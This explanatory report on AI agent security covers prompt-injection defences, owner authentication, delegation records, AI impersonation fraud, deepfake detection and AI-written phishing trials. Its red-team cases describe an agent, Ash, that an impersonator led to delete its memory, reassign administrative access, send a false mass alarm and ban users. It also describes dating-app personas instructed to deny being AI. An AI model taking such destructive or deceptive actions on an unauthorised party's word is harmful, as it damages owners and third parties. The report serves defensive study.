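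Supporters of design limits answer that a low failure rate is not a guarantee. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison recommends a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, who propose building agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt. The latest evidence fits that pattern, since Google DeepMind's AI attacker succeeded even against Gemini 4 Argon, though the model was tested without its usual protections.

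Much of the disagreement is about how many failures are tolerable. A failure rate of 0.05% may be acceptable for one person's shopping assistant, but if criminals attack a million such assistants once each, that rate would lead to about 500 thefts. A company whose agent can open every customer's file may not be able to tolerate even one failure.

For theft by outsiders, the evidence favours design limits, because they held even when researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. Training is still useful because it reduces how often an attack reaches those limits and helps with disclosures that the rules allow. The limits don't have to apply everywhere. The email assistant could read public pages and write drafts freely, and the software could ask the owner only when the assistant has read a stranger's text and then makes a call that would send private data to someone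 who isn't a permitted reader.

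## How can an agent check who gives it orders, and prove who it is?

Labels and approval requests protect an owner's data only if the software can identify the owner. Suppose a message tells the email assistant to send the television receipt to a new address. Before obeying, the assistant needs to check whether the message came from the owner or from a stranger using the owner's name. When the assistant later writes to the shop, the shop needs to know which agent is writing, because anyone can run an agent and present it as the customer's assistant. The shop also needs to know who authorized the agent and what they authorized it to do.

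Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A shop can identify the assistant correctly and still pay a refund that the owner never wanted. Authentication is checking a party's identity, and authorisation is deciding what that party may do.

### The false owner in a new chat

In their two-week trial of OpenClaw agents, Shapira and colleagues tested whether an agent could recognise its owner. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash kept asking it for private information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not Chris's, and refused again.

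Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation, in which it had been suspicious. It judged from the name and the tone of the messages that the researcher was Chris, its owner, and did not check the ID. On the researcher's orders, it accepted a shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

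Ash had the right method for checking identity but used it only once. In ordinary software, a programmer writes an identity check that runs on every request, whereas here the model decided each time whether to check. Keeping conversations separate can stop one person's secrets from reaching another, but it also stopped Ash's warning about this researcher from reaching the new channel.

In a later test, Natalie Shapira posed as Chris in the same way. She invented an emergency, telling Ash that a named man was trying to harm Chris and others, and ordered it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira about the message. She had named the man after a biblical villain, so the message defamed no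 real person. But because it came from Ash's genuine account, recipients who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong.

Several researchers tried and failed to pass as an owner before one succeeded. An attacker has good reason to keep trying, because an agent can give its owner's word great weight. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash for over an hour to leave the Discord server, and Ash repeatedly agreed to go, but one message from its owner, the real Chris, reversed this at once.

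### From a name to a signature

A display name is the weakest evidence of identity, because anyone can type it. A fixed user ID is better, because an impostor would have to take over the owner's account to use it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. This would probably have stopped the attacker who impersonated Chris. However, Ash could edit its own instruction files, so a later attacker who got past the check could also replace the ID. The ID is safer in software that the agent cannot change. It also works only on Discord, so an agent that takes orders by email and text message needs another way to check identity there.

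An account number also fails as proof of identity if someone steals the account. In another of the study's cases, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they confirmed their view by messaging the Discord account, whose user replied that he was still Andy. A thief would have given the same answer. The agents then reassured each other, although both were relying on the same account.

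A shared secret, such as a password, works on any platform, but the owner has to reveal it to use it. This is a particular problem with agents, because a password typed into a chat enters the model's context, and anyone who gets the agent to repeat it can then pose as the owner. Ordinary software should therefore check the password before the message reaches the model, and pass on only the result of the check.

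A cryptographic signature lets the owner prove they hold a secret without revealing it. The owner's device creates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the device and a public key that anyone may have. The device uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature was made with that private key for that message.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, shows how this is possible. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner's phone calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, divides it by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, the agent's software calculates 16³, which is 4,096, divides it by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. The software doesn't need the private key for this check. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key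 from the public one. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long to make that impractical, and real systems sign a short mathematical digest of the message.

### A signed challenge and reply

A signature alone doesn't show that the owner is present, because an eavesdropper can copy an old signed message and send it again. The agent's software can prevent this by asking for a signature on something new. If the false Chris had opened a private channel with an agent protected in this way, the exchange would have run like this:

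1. The person in the new channel asks the agent to delete its memory files.
2. The software recognises a request that only the owner may make and holds it. It creates a long random number, the challenge, and combines it with the agent's name, the time and a description of the request.
3. It sends this package to the device that the owner registered when setting up the agent. The device displays the request and asks for a fingerprint or PIN.
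4. If the owner agrees, the device signs the whole package with the private key and returns the signature.
5. The software checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that nobody has used it before. Only then does it release the request.

The real Chris would have seen a request he never made and declined it. The random number in the package stops an attacker from reusing an old signature, and the agent's name stops them from presenting a signature meant for one agent to another. Because the package also describes the request, an attacker cannot use the owner's consent to a harmless action as consent to a destructive one. The model has no part in the check, so a persuasive message cannot get the check skipped.

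The exchange proves that someone with the registered device approved the request, but not that they understood it or acted freely. It also doesn't protect the session that follows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who sent people to imitation websites that passed everything on to a real identity check. When the victims completed the check, the criminals captured the approved session and used it. Passkeys, a common form of signed login, offer some protection because the signature includes the website's address, so a signature made for an imitation site fails at the real one. However, a thief who steals a session after login can use it without a signature.

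Owners also lose their phones. If the agent then accepts weaker proof, such as a photograph, attackers will use that instead. When the researcher posing as Andy offered other ways to prove his identity, Doug replied that accepting them would be "letting you define what counts as proof". The reasoning was sound, but Shapira and colleagues point out that refusing would also have locked out a real owner who had lost access. The owner therefore has to arrange recovery in advance, for example by registering a second device.

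### A delegation record for the email assistant

When the email assistant writes to the shop, the shop could ask the owner to confirm every message, but then the owner might as well do the errand. A delegation record avoids this. The owner signs a statement of what the assistant may do, and the assistant presents it to the shop. For the television refund, a record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
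|---|---|
| Owner | The customer's public key, which the shop has linked to the customer's account |
| Agent | The email assistant's own public key |
| Permitted actions | Ask about the television order; request a refund of up to $300 |
| Refund destination | The card that paid for the television |
| Passing the authority on | Not allowed |
| Expiry | 14 days after signing |
| Revocation | A serial number that the shop looks up in a list of cancelled records |
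| Signature | The owner's, covering every line above |

The shop checks the owner's signature, the expiry date and the list of cancelled records. It then sends the assistant a challenge of its own, which the assistant's software signs with the assistant's private key. That shows which agent is acting, and the record shows on whose authority. These are some of the things that could go wrong:

| Event | Does the record prevent harm? |
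|---|---|
| A stranger's agent asks for the refund in the customer's name | Yes, because no record names that agent |
| A thief copies the record and presents it | Yes, because the thief can't answer the challenge |
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant order a gift card | Yes, because the record doesn't permit purchases |
| A hidden instruction asks for the refund to go to another card | Yes, because the record fixes the destination |
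| The owner cancels the record, but the assistant carries on | Yes, once the shop consults the updated list |
| The assistant includes the owner's home address for no reason | No |
| The assistant accepts $50 when the shop owes $300 | No |
| Someone tricks the owner into signing a record for another agent | No |

A record limits what the assistant can do in the owner's name, but doesn't improve its judgement within those limits. It also works only where the other side checks it. The shop's record doesn't stop the assistant from forwarding the inbox to a stranger, so the mail service would need to enforce its own limits. Revocation also takes time. If the shop downloads the list of revoked records once an hour, a revoked record can work for up to an hour longer. Records that expire sooner depend less on the list, but the owner has to sign more often.

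This is harder when an agent passes its authority on. If the owner did allow the assistant to hire a second agent, the second agent should receive no more authority than the first, and usually less. The shop would have to check a chain of signatures and reject it if any link added a permission.

Most services already offer a simpler form of delegation through a standard called OAuth. The owner logs in to the service, which issues the agent a token, a string of characters that gives access to only certain functions. Shapira and colleagues give the example of letting an agent read a Google calendar but not change it. The agent never receives the password, and the owner can cancel the token. But an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, and its permissions are often broad. For example, it might allow an agent to send mail without restricting the recipients or the content.

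### The confused deputy

A correctly identified agent can still be a "confused deputy" and use its authority for the wrong person. Norm Hardy, who described this problem in 1988, gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics, and users could choose the file where it saved its output. One user chose the company's billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permissions.

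Ash made the same mistake with people. A researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie Shapira. Nobody had faked an identity. Discord allowed the removals because Ash was an administrator, although the person behind the order had no authority to ban anyone.

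The software has to check the rights of the person who caused a request as well as those of the agent making it. In the Discord case, it would have traced the ban list to someone who was not an administrator and refused the request. A stricter identity check on Ash would not have changed the outcome. Tracing a request to a person is easy when a user clicks a button, but difficult when an agent has read an owner's request, three emails and a shared document before acting. Information-flow labels are one way to keep track of these sources.

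Criminals have used the same weakness. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking group it calls GTG-50020 put hostile instructions into the automated system an AI company used for evaluations. The system was authorized to hold the company's credentials and disclosed them, including keys to several AI providers' models.

### Stolen credentials

If an identity check relies on a secret that can be copied, a thief who copies it can pass as the owner. The keys that programs use to access AI models are such secrets. A company's software sends its key with each request to the model, and the provider treats the request as the company's own and bills the company for it.

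Anthropic's report describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment not to publish it. The intruders took AI keys during several of these break-ins and used one for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity company and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation. Another attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

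Such a thief can sell the key, run attacks at the victim's expense and make the attacks appear to come from the victim. This disguise weakens the provider's defences, because investigators trace the attack to an innocent customer, and closing that customer's account punishes the wrong party. Attackers can look for credentials in many places. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that developers had left inside. Another group sold "cheap" access to Claude, installed software that stole its customers' logins and then sold the logins.

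Anthropic says every key came from its customers' systems. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because keys often turn up in public code. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Short-lived credentials help here too. If tokens had expired every hour, the thief would have needed about 500 to cover the three weeks. Tying each token to a private key inside the owner's hardware is stronger, because every request then needs a fresh signature and a copied token is useless elsewhere. Neither measure stops an intruder who can still send requests from the victim's computer, so spending limits and alarms for unusual activity are also useful.

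### Agents that look like human visitors

When an agent uses its owner's browser, it looks to a website like a logged-in customer. The login identifies the account but doesn't show that an agent is using it. Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have been fighting over this since 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) demanded that all AI agents act transparently in its store and accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and Amazon then sued in November 2025.

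Every browser sends a line of text with its requests to identify itself, and Comet's disguise is to send the same line as Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* notes that other browsers built on Chrome's code, such as Vivaldi and Brave, often do this too, because some sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Even Chrome's line mentions Mozilla and Safari, for historical reasons. The line is not good evidence of identity, because any program can send any text.

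In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court soon suspended the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. As *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains, American hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

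Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user can't be the only one acting. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and Amazon would be just as unhappy. But it concedes that traffic from a user's computer doesn't prove that the user is directing it, since a company could send its own commands through the browser.

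Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts of this case. The reasoning may not apply to agents that run on their maker's computers, as OpenAI's Dots do. The court also did not decide whether an agent must identify itself.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place. Amazon has since turned from hacking law to contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify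 itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

Amazon has a reasonable security argument, because a shop that can't tell an agent from its customer can't watch for agents that strangers have taken over. It also has a commercial motive, because sellers pay for prominent places in its search results and an agent can ignore those placements.

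### Signed web agents

Agents could identify themselves to websites by signing their requests. The best-known scheme, Web Bot Auth, builds on a 2024 internet standard for signing web traffic, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force began working on it in 2025. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key on its web domain. Each request carries a signature that covers the site's address and a short validity period, and the site fetches the public key to check the signature. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and OpenAI, for its ChatGPT agent, adopted early versions in 2025.

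With such a signature, the shop can verify that a request comes from, say, OpenAI's agent. It still needs a login or a delegation record to know which customer the agent is working for and what that customer has allowed. The scheme suits agents that run on the operator's servers, where the private key is safe. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, so anyone who downloaded it could extract a key built into the program. Perplexity would have to sign requests on its servers or issue a separate key to every copy.

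The larger obstacle is that signing is voluntary. Identifying an agent makes it easier to block, and Amazon has shown that it will block agents. Honest operators will sign where sites give them better access in return, but fraudsters will keep imitating human visitors. A site can therefore use a valid signature to recognize a known agent, but can infer little about a visitor that doesn't sign.

### Standards in late 2026

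The basic tools, signatures and limited tokens, are old and well tested, and standards bodies are now working out how to apply them to agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues note that the initiative made agent identity, authorisation and security priority areas. It does not place any obligations on companies.

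The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, published a white paper on agents in October 2025. It found that existing standards work fairly well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation, but leave gaps when agents work across organisations, run for long periods without their owner or hand tasks to other agents. It also argued that an agent should act visibly on its owner's behalf instead of logging in as the owner. A shop's records would then show that the assistant requested the refund for the customer, which is a record Comet's design does not give Amazon.

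Protocols for connecting agents cover part of this. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools, uses OAuth for access over the web. It forbids tools from forwarding the tokens they receive to other services, partly to avoid confused deputies. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now under the Linux Foundation, has each agent publish a "card" that lists its skills and the kind of login it requires. The publisher can sign the card, which proves who wrote it but not that the agent is honest or competent. Google's separate payment protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closest to the delegation record above because it uses signed statements of what the customer wants to buy and on what terms.

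These methods cover only part of the television errand. The owner can already give the assistant a token with limited access to the inbox, but an ordinary shop has no agreed way to read a signed $300 limit in an email from a stranger's agent.

### The privacy objection

If every agent had to carry a permanent identity, websites could track it from one site to the next. A personal agent with a single public key would show the same key to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a political party. If any two of them compared records, they could link the visits, even if the owner never gave a name. People can now read most of the web without identifying themselves, but they would lose that ability if they sent such an agent to read it for them.

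The technology doesn't require this. A Web Bot Auth signature can be the same for all of an operator's users, so a site learns the company's name but not the customer's. Owners can use a different key for each site, as they already do with passkeys. With an anonymous credential, an agent can prove one fact, such as that a real person is responsible for it, without revealing who that person is. All three methods make abuse harder to trace, because a site that bans one misbehaving agent can't easily recognise the same owner's next one. Shared signatures also favour large companies, since a site is more likely to accept OpenAI's agent than one a student wrote.

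Educated Guesswork objects that if a website can use its terms of service to make software identify itself, and then block the software it doesn't like, it can do the same to ad blockers. On this view, a browser acts on its user's behalf, and the site has no right to choose which browser the user runs.

These objections are strongest when an agent reads public pages and weakest when it spends money. A customer who asks for a refund has already told the shop who they are, so a signed record of the agent's authority reveals little more and protects both sides. An agent that only looks up the shop's price-match policy doesn't need to say whose agent it is.

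## How is AI used to impersonate people, and what exposes it?

AI can now copy a voice, which is usually the only thing an employee can use to identify the finance director on a call, whereas an agent's software can check a signature before it obeys an order. The impostors in the cases below use AI and usually target people, unlike the strangers who posed as an agent's owner.

### Voices, faces, prose and paperwork

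Cloning a voice requires a recording of the speaker. As *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains, one neural network reduces the recording to a compact description of the voice. A second uses that description to read any text aloud in that voice, or to make someone else's speech sound like it. The paper cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough for a close match. Anyone who has spoken in an online video has published more than that. Face-swapping software tracks an impostor's expressions and redraws them on someone else's face.

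Language models can copy a writing style from examples. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described an operation it linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin. The operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. In another case, an Iranian actor cloned the voices of three writers for propaganda. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates published human rights reports under the identity of a real Swiss organisation.

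Clumsy language used to expose many impostors, but it's no longer a reliable sign. One operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

### What an agent adds to a recording

Unlike a recording, an agent can answer questions its maker didn't foresee. If it keeps notes, it can ask next week about an illness that someone mentioned today. It can hold such conversations with thousands of people at once.

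Anthropic's best example is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China, which advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of 117 a minute. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins, so longer conversations earned the studio more.

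About a quarter of the studio's profiles belonged to real gig workers, who took live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps look authentic. The AI personas had instructions to deflect requests for calls and never admit that they were automated. This suggests that live video was still hard to fake on this scale in the spring of 2026, though workers may simply have been cheaper.

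The message count is good evidence of the fraud's scale because the messages came from Anthropic's own model, but Anthropic gives no figure for the users' losses. The fraud was not visible in any single exchange because the studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

### A company and a secretary of state

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* describes an early case of voice fraud against a company, in which an energy firm lost €220,000 in 2019 to someone imitating a chief executive's voice. The public account came from the firm's insurer, which didn't name the firm, so outsiders can't check whether the voice was synthetic or a good mimic's.

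In a much larger and better documented case in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about HK$200 million ($25 million) in 15 transfers after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had doubted the first message but stopped doubting after seeing familiar faces on the call. Hong Kong police made the case public, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage.

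In June 2025 someone used a cloned voice and AI-written texts to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable reported by The Washington Post. The display name looked like an official email address, a trick similar to the one that fooled the agent Ash. Officials said the attempts had failed.

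### Remote workers from North Korea

North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs under false identities and earn money for its weapons programme. Anthropic (2025) found that such workers used Claude to invent work histories, tailor applications, get help during coding tests and do the work once hired. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their use, other programming 29% and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of their use was consistent with the workers already having a job.

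Anthropic concludes that these workers can't write basic code or professional English without AI. If so, North Korea no longer has to train each of them for years. The chat records probably support only a weaker claim, because people ask for help with what they can't do, so their questions make them look less able than they are. The sample questions Anthropic published are also simulated, which makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to judge.

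In these cases a real person does the job, apparently well enough to satisfy employers, but conceals their identity, their location and where their salary goes. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), such workers have also used their access to copy sensitive company data and to help with other North Korean cybercrime.

### How much money people lose

The same report has official figures on AI and fraud. As SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) notes, it is the first annual report from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center with a section on AI. It covers 2025, the latest full year, and counts complaints that mention AI separately:

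| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and false emergencies | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Posing as government | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
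| All types, including others | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into paying a criminal, usually by posing as a manager or supplier. The romance row includes just over $5 million from "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims aged 60 or over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but suffered 39% of the losses.

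The FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, and it points to the gap between the $632 million of investment fraud that victims linked to AI and the total of more than $8 billion. The claim is plausible, since a victim fooled by a clone has no reason to mention AI. But the gap doesn't prove it, because many of the other frauds may not have used AI at all. The count could also include some frauds that didn't use AI. A victim who put money into a fake AI trading scheme might mention AI even if a person wrote every message. The $893 million therefore measures the losses that victims linked to AI. It doesn't show how much of that money criminals would have stolen without AI.

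### Can people hear the difference?

People can't reliably detect AI-generated speech by ear. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. The fakes were equally hard to spot in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time, and judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The 80% figure is more relevant to fraud, because an employee on the phone is probably wondering whether the caller is the boss, not whether the voice is AI.

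In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each judged whether the voices in 16 recordings of scam calls were AI or human, and only 37.5% of the 352 judgements were right. The listeners were in effect guessing, since a measure that allows for their general tendency to answer "human" put their ability to tell the voices apart at about zero. Their score was below the 50% expected by chance, but this probably doesn't mean that people are reliably wrong, because the mistakes were concentrated on particular recordings. The study also had very few listeners.

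People's accuracy at detecting deepfake voices varies widely with the voices and the task. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many earlier studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%, while one found 16% for recordings that mixed real and fake speech.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested only unfamiliar voices, but suggests that a clone may be less convincing to a partner or close friend. In one earlier study, students detected the clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. That result is compatible with the suggestion, because students know a professor's voice far less well than a partner's. An employee's knowledge of a finance director's voice is probably closer to a student's knowledge of a professor's.

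Laboratory tests may overstate how well people detect fake voices. Participants know that some of the voices are fake and can concentrate on the sound, while the victim of a fake distress call is frightened and has had no warning. But the victim can ask the caller questions, which a participant listening to a recording can't do.

People are no better at spotting fake video. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found average accuracy of 57% for video and 62% for audio. Both estimates were uncertain enough that people may have done no better than guessing.

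### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Software can pick up traces of fakery that people miss, but it also makes mistakes. Detectors tend to do worse on fakes from the internet than on the collections their developers used, partly because new generators leave different traces. When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than it catches fakes.

Suppose a bank receives a million calls a year, and 100 of them use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine callers. All these numbers are hypothetical. The detector catches 95 fakes, but it also flags 1% of 999,900 genuine calls, which is 9,999. The chance that a flagged call is fake is

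95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the fraud alarms are false, so the staff who investigate them will soon stop taking them seriously.

The bank can do better by using the detector only where a fake would be costly. Suppose 10,000 of the calls ask for a payment to a new account, and all 100 fakes are among them:

| | All calls | Calls asking to pay a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
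| Fakes caught | 95 | 95 |
| Fakes missed | 5 | 5 |
| Genuine callers flagged | 9,999 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but now about half its alarms are real. It still misses five fakes. With only 10,000 such calls, the bank could confirm every request through another channel, which might catch those five as well.

### Checks that don't depend on the voice

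The simplest such check is to hang up and call back. The employee looks up the finance director's number in the company directory and asks whether the request is real. The number must not come from the suspicious call or message, because a fraudster would give his own. He would then have to control the director's phone as well as imitate the voice. Criminals can sometimes take over a number by getting the phone company to move it to their own SIM card, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise. A family can call back in the same way, or agree on a secret word in advance.

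Requiring two people to approve a large payment helps only if they check it separately. If a second Arup employee had joined the same video call, they would have seen the same fake colleagues. The second person should confirm the request through a channel the first person didn't supply. The bank's software should also block the payment until both have approved it, so that one employee can't bypass the rule under pressure from an urgent call.

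These checks take time, and a fraudster will invent a reason to hurry. But checking is far more reliable than trying to recover the money afterwards. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and helped freeze $679 million, or 58%. The frozen money was about 3% of all losses reported that year.

Employers need different checks, because a remote worker with a false identity will answer a call-back. The FBI describes interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't match the words, or a cough was heard but not seen. Such signs are worth noticing, but they will probably disappear as the software improves, and they don't expose a real person with false papers. An employer can contact the applicant's university and former employers, using contact details it finds itself. It can also meet the applicant once in person and check that the identity document and the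 salary account have the same name. An accomplice could still attend the meeting, so new employees should start with little access to company data. These checks should apply to every applicant, since a foreign accent or a poor connection is not evidence of fraud.

### Provenance marks

Software can look for a mark that records where a file came from, instead of guessing from the sound or picture. One kind of mark is a signed statement attached to the file, which names the camera or AI system that made the file and lists later edits. The signature is the same kind that an agent can use to prove its identity. The other kind is a watermark, a faint pattern in the sound or image that people don't notice but software can find.

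A signed statement is hard to forge, but a screenshot or new recording doesn't carry it over. A watermark can survive some copying, though heavy compression or editing may damage it, and someone who runs an open-weight voice model can leave it out. A valid mark is useful evidence that AI made a file, but a missing mark is almost no evidence that a person did. Marks are more useful for proving that something is genuine. A company could sign its chief executive's public statements, and journalists could then distrust any that lack the signature. Most people have no equivalent way to check an ordinary phone call.

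### Legal duties to disclose AI

The European Union now requires some of these marks and labels under its AI Act. Reed Smith, a law firm, explains that most of the transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That deadline has now passed, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day, so these rules are in force in December 2026:

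| Rule | In force since |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text published on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones |
| Do not use AI to make intimate deepfakes without consent | 2 December 2026 |

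Companies don't have to label deepfakes they made before August. Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The EU has also published a code of practice on how to mark and label content. The code is voluntary, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but companies must still meet the duties it is meant to help them with.

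US regulators have relied more on rules against deception and unwanted calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law that restricts automated calls. A Federal Trade Commission rule, in effect since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or government agency, with or without AI.

Disclosure duties are more likely to work on companies with a name, a bank account and an app store listing than on fraudsters, who are already breaking the law and won't label a cloned voice. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's case had all three, although the users were in the United States. If a studio ran the same service in the EU, its instruction that the personas must never admit to being automated would be strong evidence of a breach, and regulators wouldn't have to show how much money each user had lost.

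## Does phishing written by AI fool more people?

AI could make phishing more effective by writing better messages or tailoring each one to its recipient. It could also save criminals time. Spear phishing, which is tailored to one person, used to be slow because someone had to research each victim and write each message. Researchers have now sent AI-written phishing messages to thousands of people and counted how many clicked the link.

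### How researchers tested it

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial with 101 volunteers, recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their university and field, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group received a reworked spam email, and a second group received a message the researchers wrote themselves using published advice on persuasion. For the other two groups, AI looked up each person online and wrote them an individual message. In one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the message before sending it.

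Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. They found public information about 4,010 of them. AI wrote personalised messages to 3,310 of these people, and a senior researcher wrote to another 100, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the message. The remaining 600 received a generic message, as did the 3,731 employees about whom no public information was found. Half of the generic messages used a text written by a person, and the other half used one written by AI.

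In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing messages in a survey, rather than sending the messages to their inboxes. This produced 1,436 ratings. The messages used details that participants had supplied about their own jobs, in four increasing amounts.

| | University volunteers | University staff | Survey of workers |
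|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 7,741 | 180 |
| What they expected | Marketing emails | A phishing exercise, at an unknown time | Simulated phishing |
| Model that wrote the personalised messages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-4, a small open-weight model | GPT-4o |
| Spam filter | Working normally | Set to let the messages through | None |
| What researchers measured | Clicks | Clicks | Ratings and stated intentions |

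### How many people clicked

The table gives the results of the two trials that measured clicks. The volunteer counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the staff counts include only delivered messages.

| Message | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Volunteers: human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
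| Volunteers: AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Volunteers: AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Staff: generic, written by a person | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% | 3–5% |
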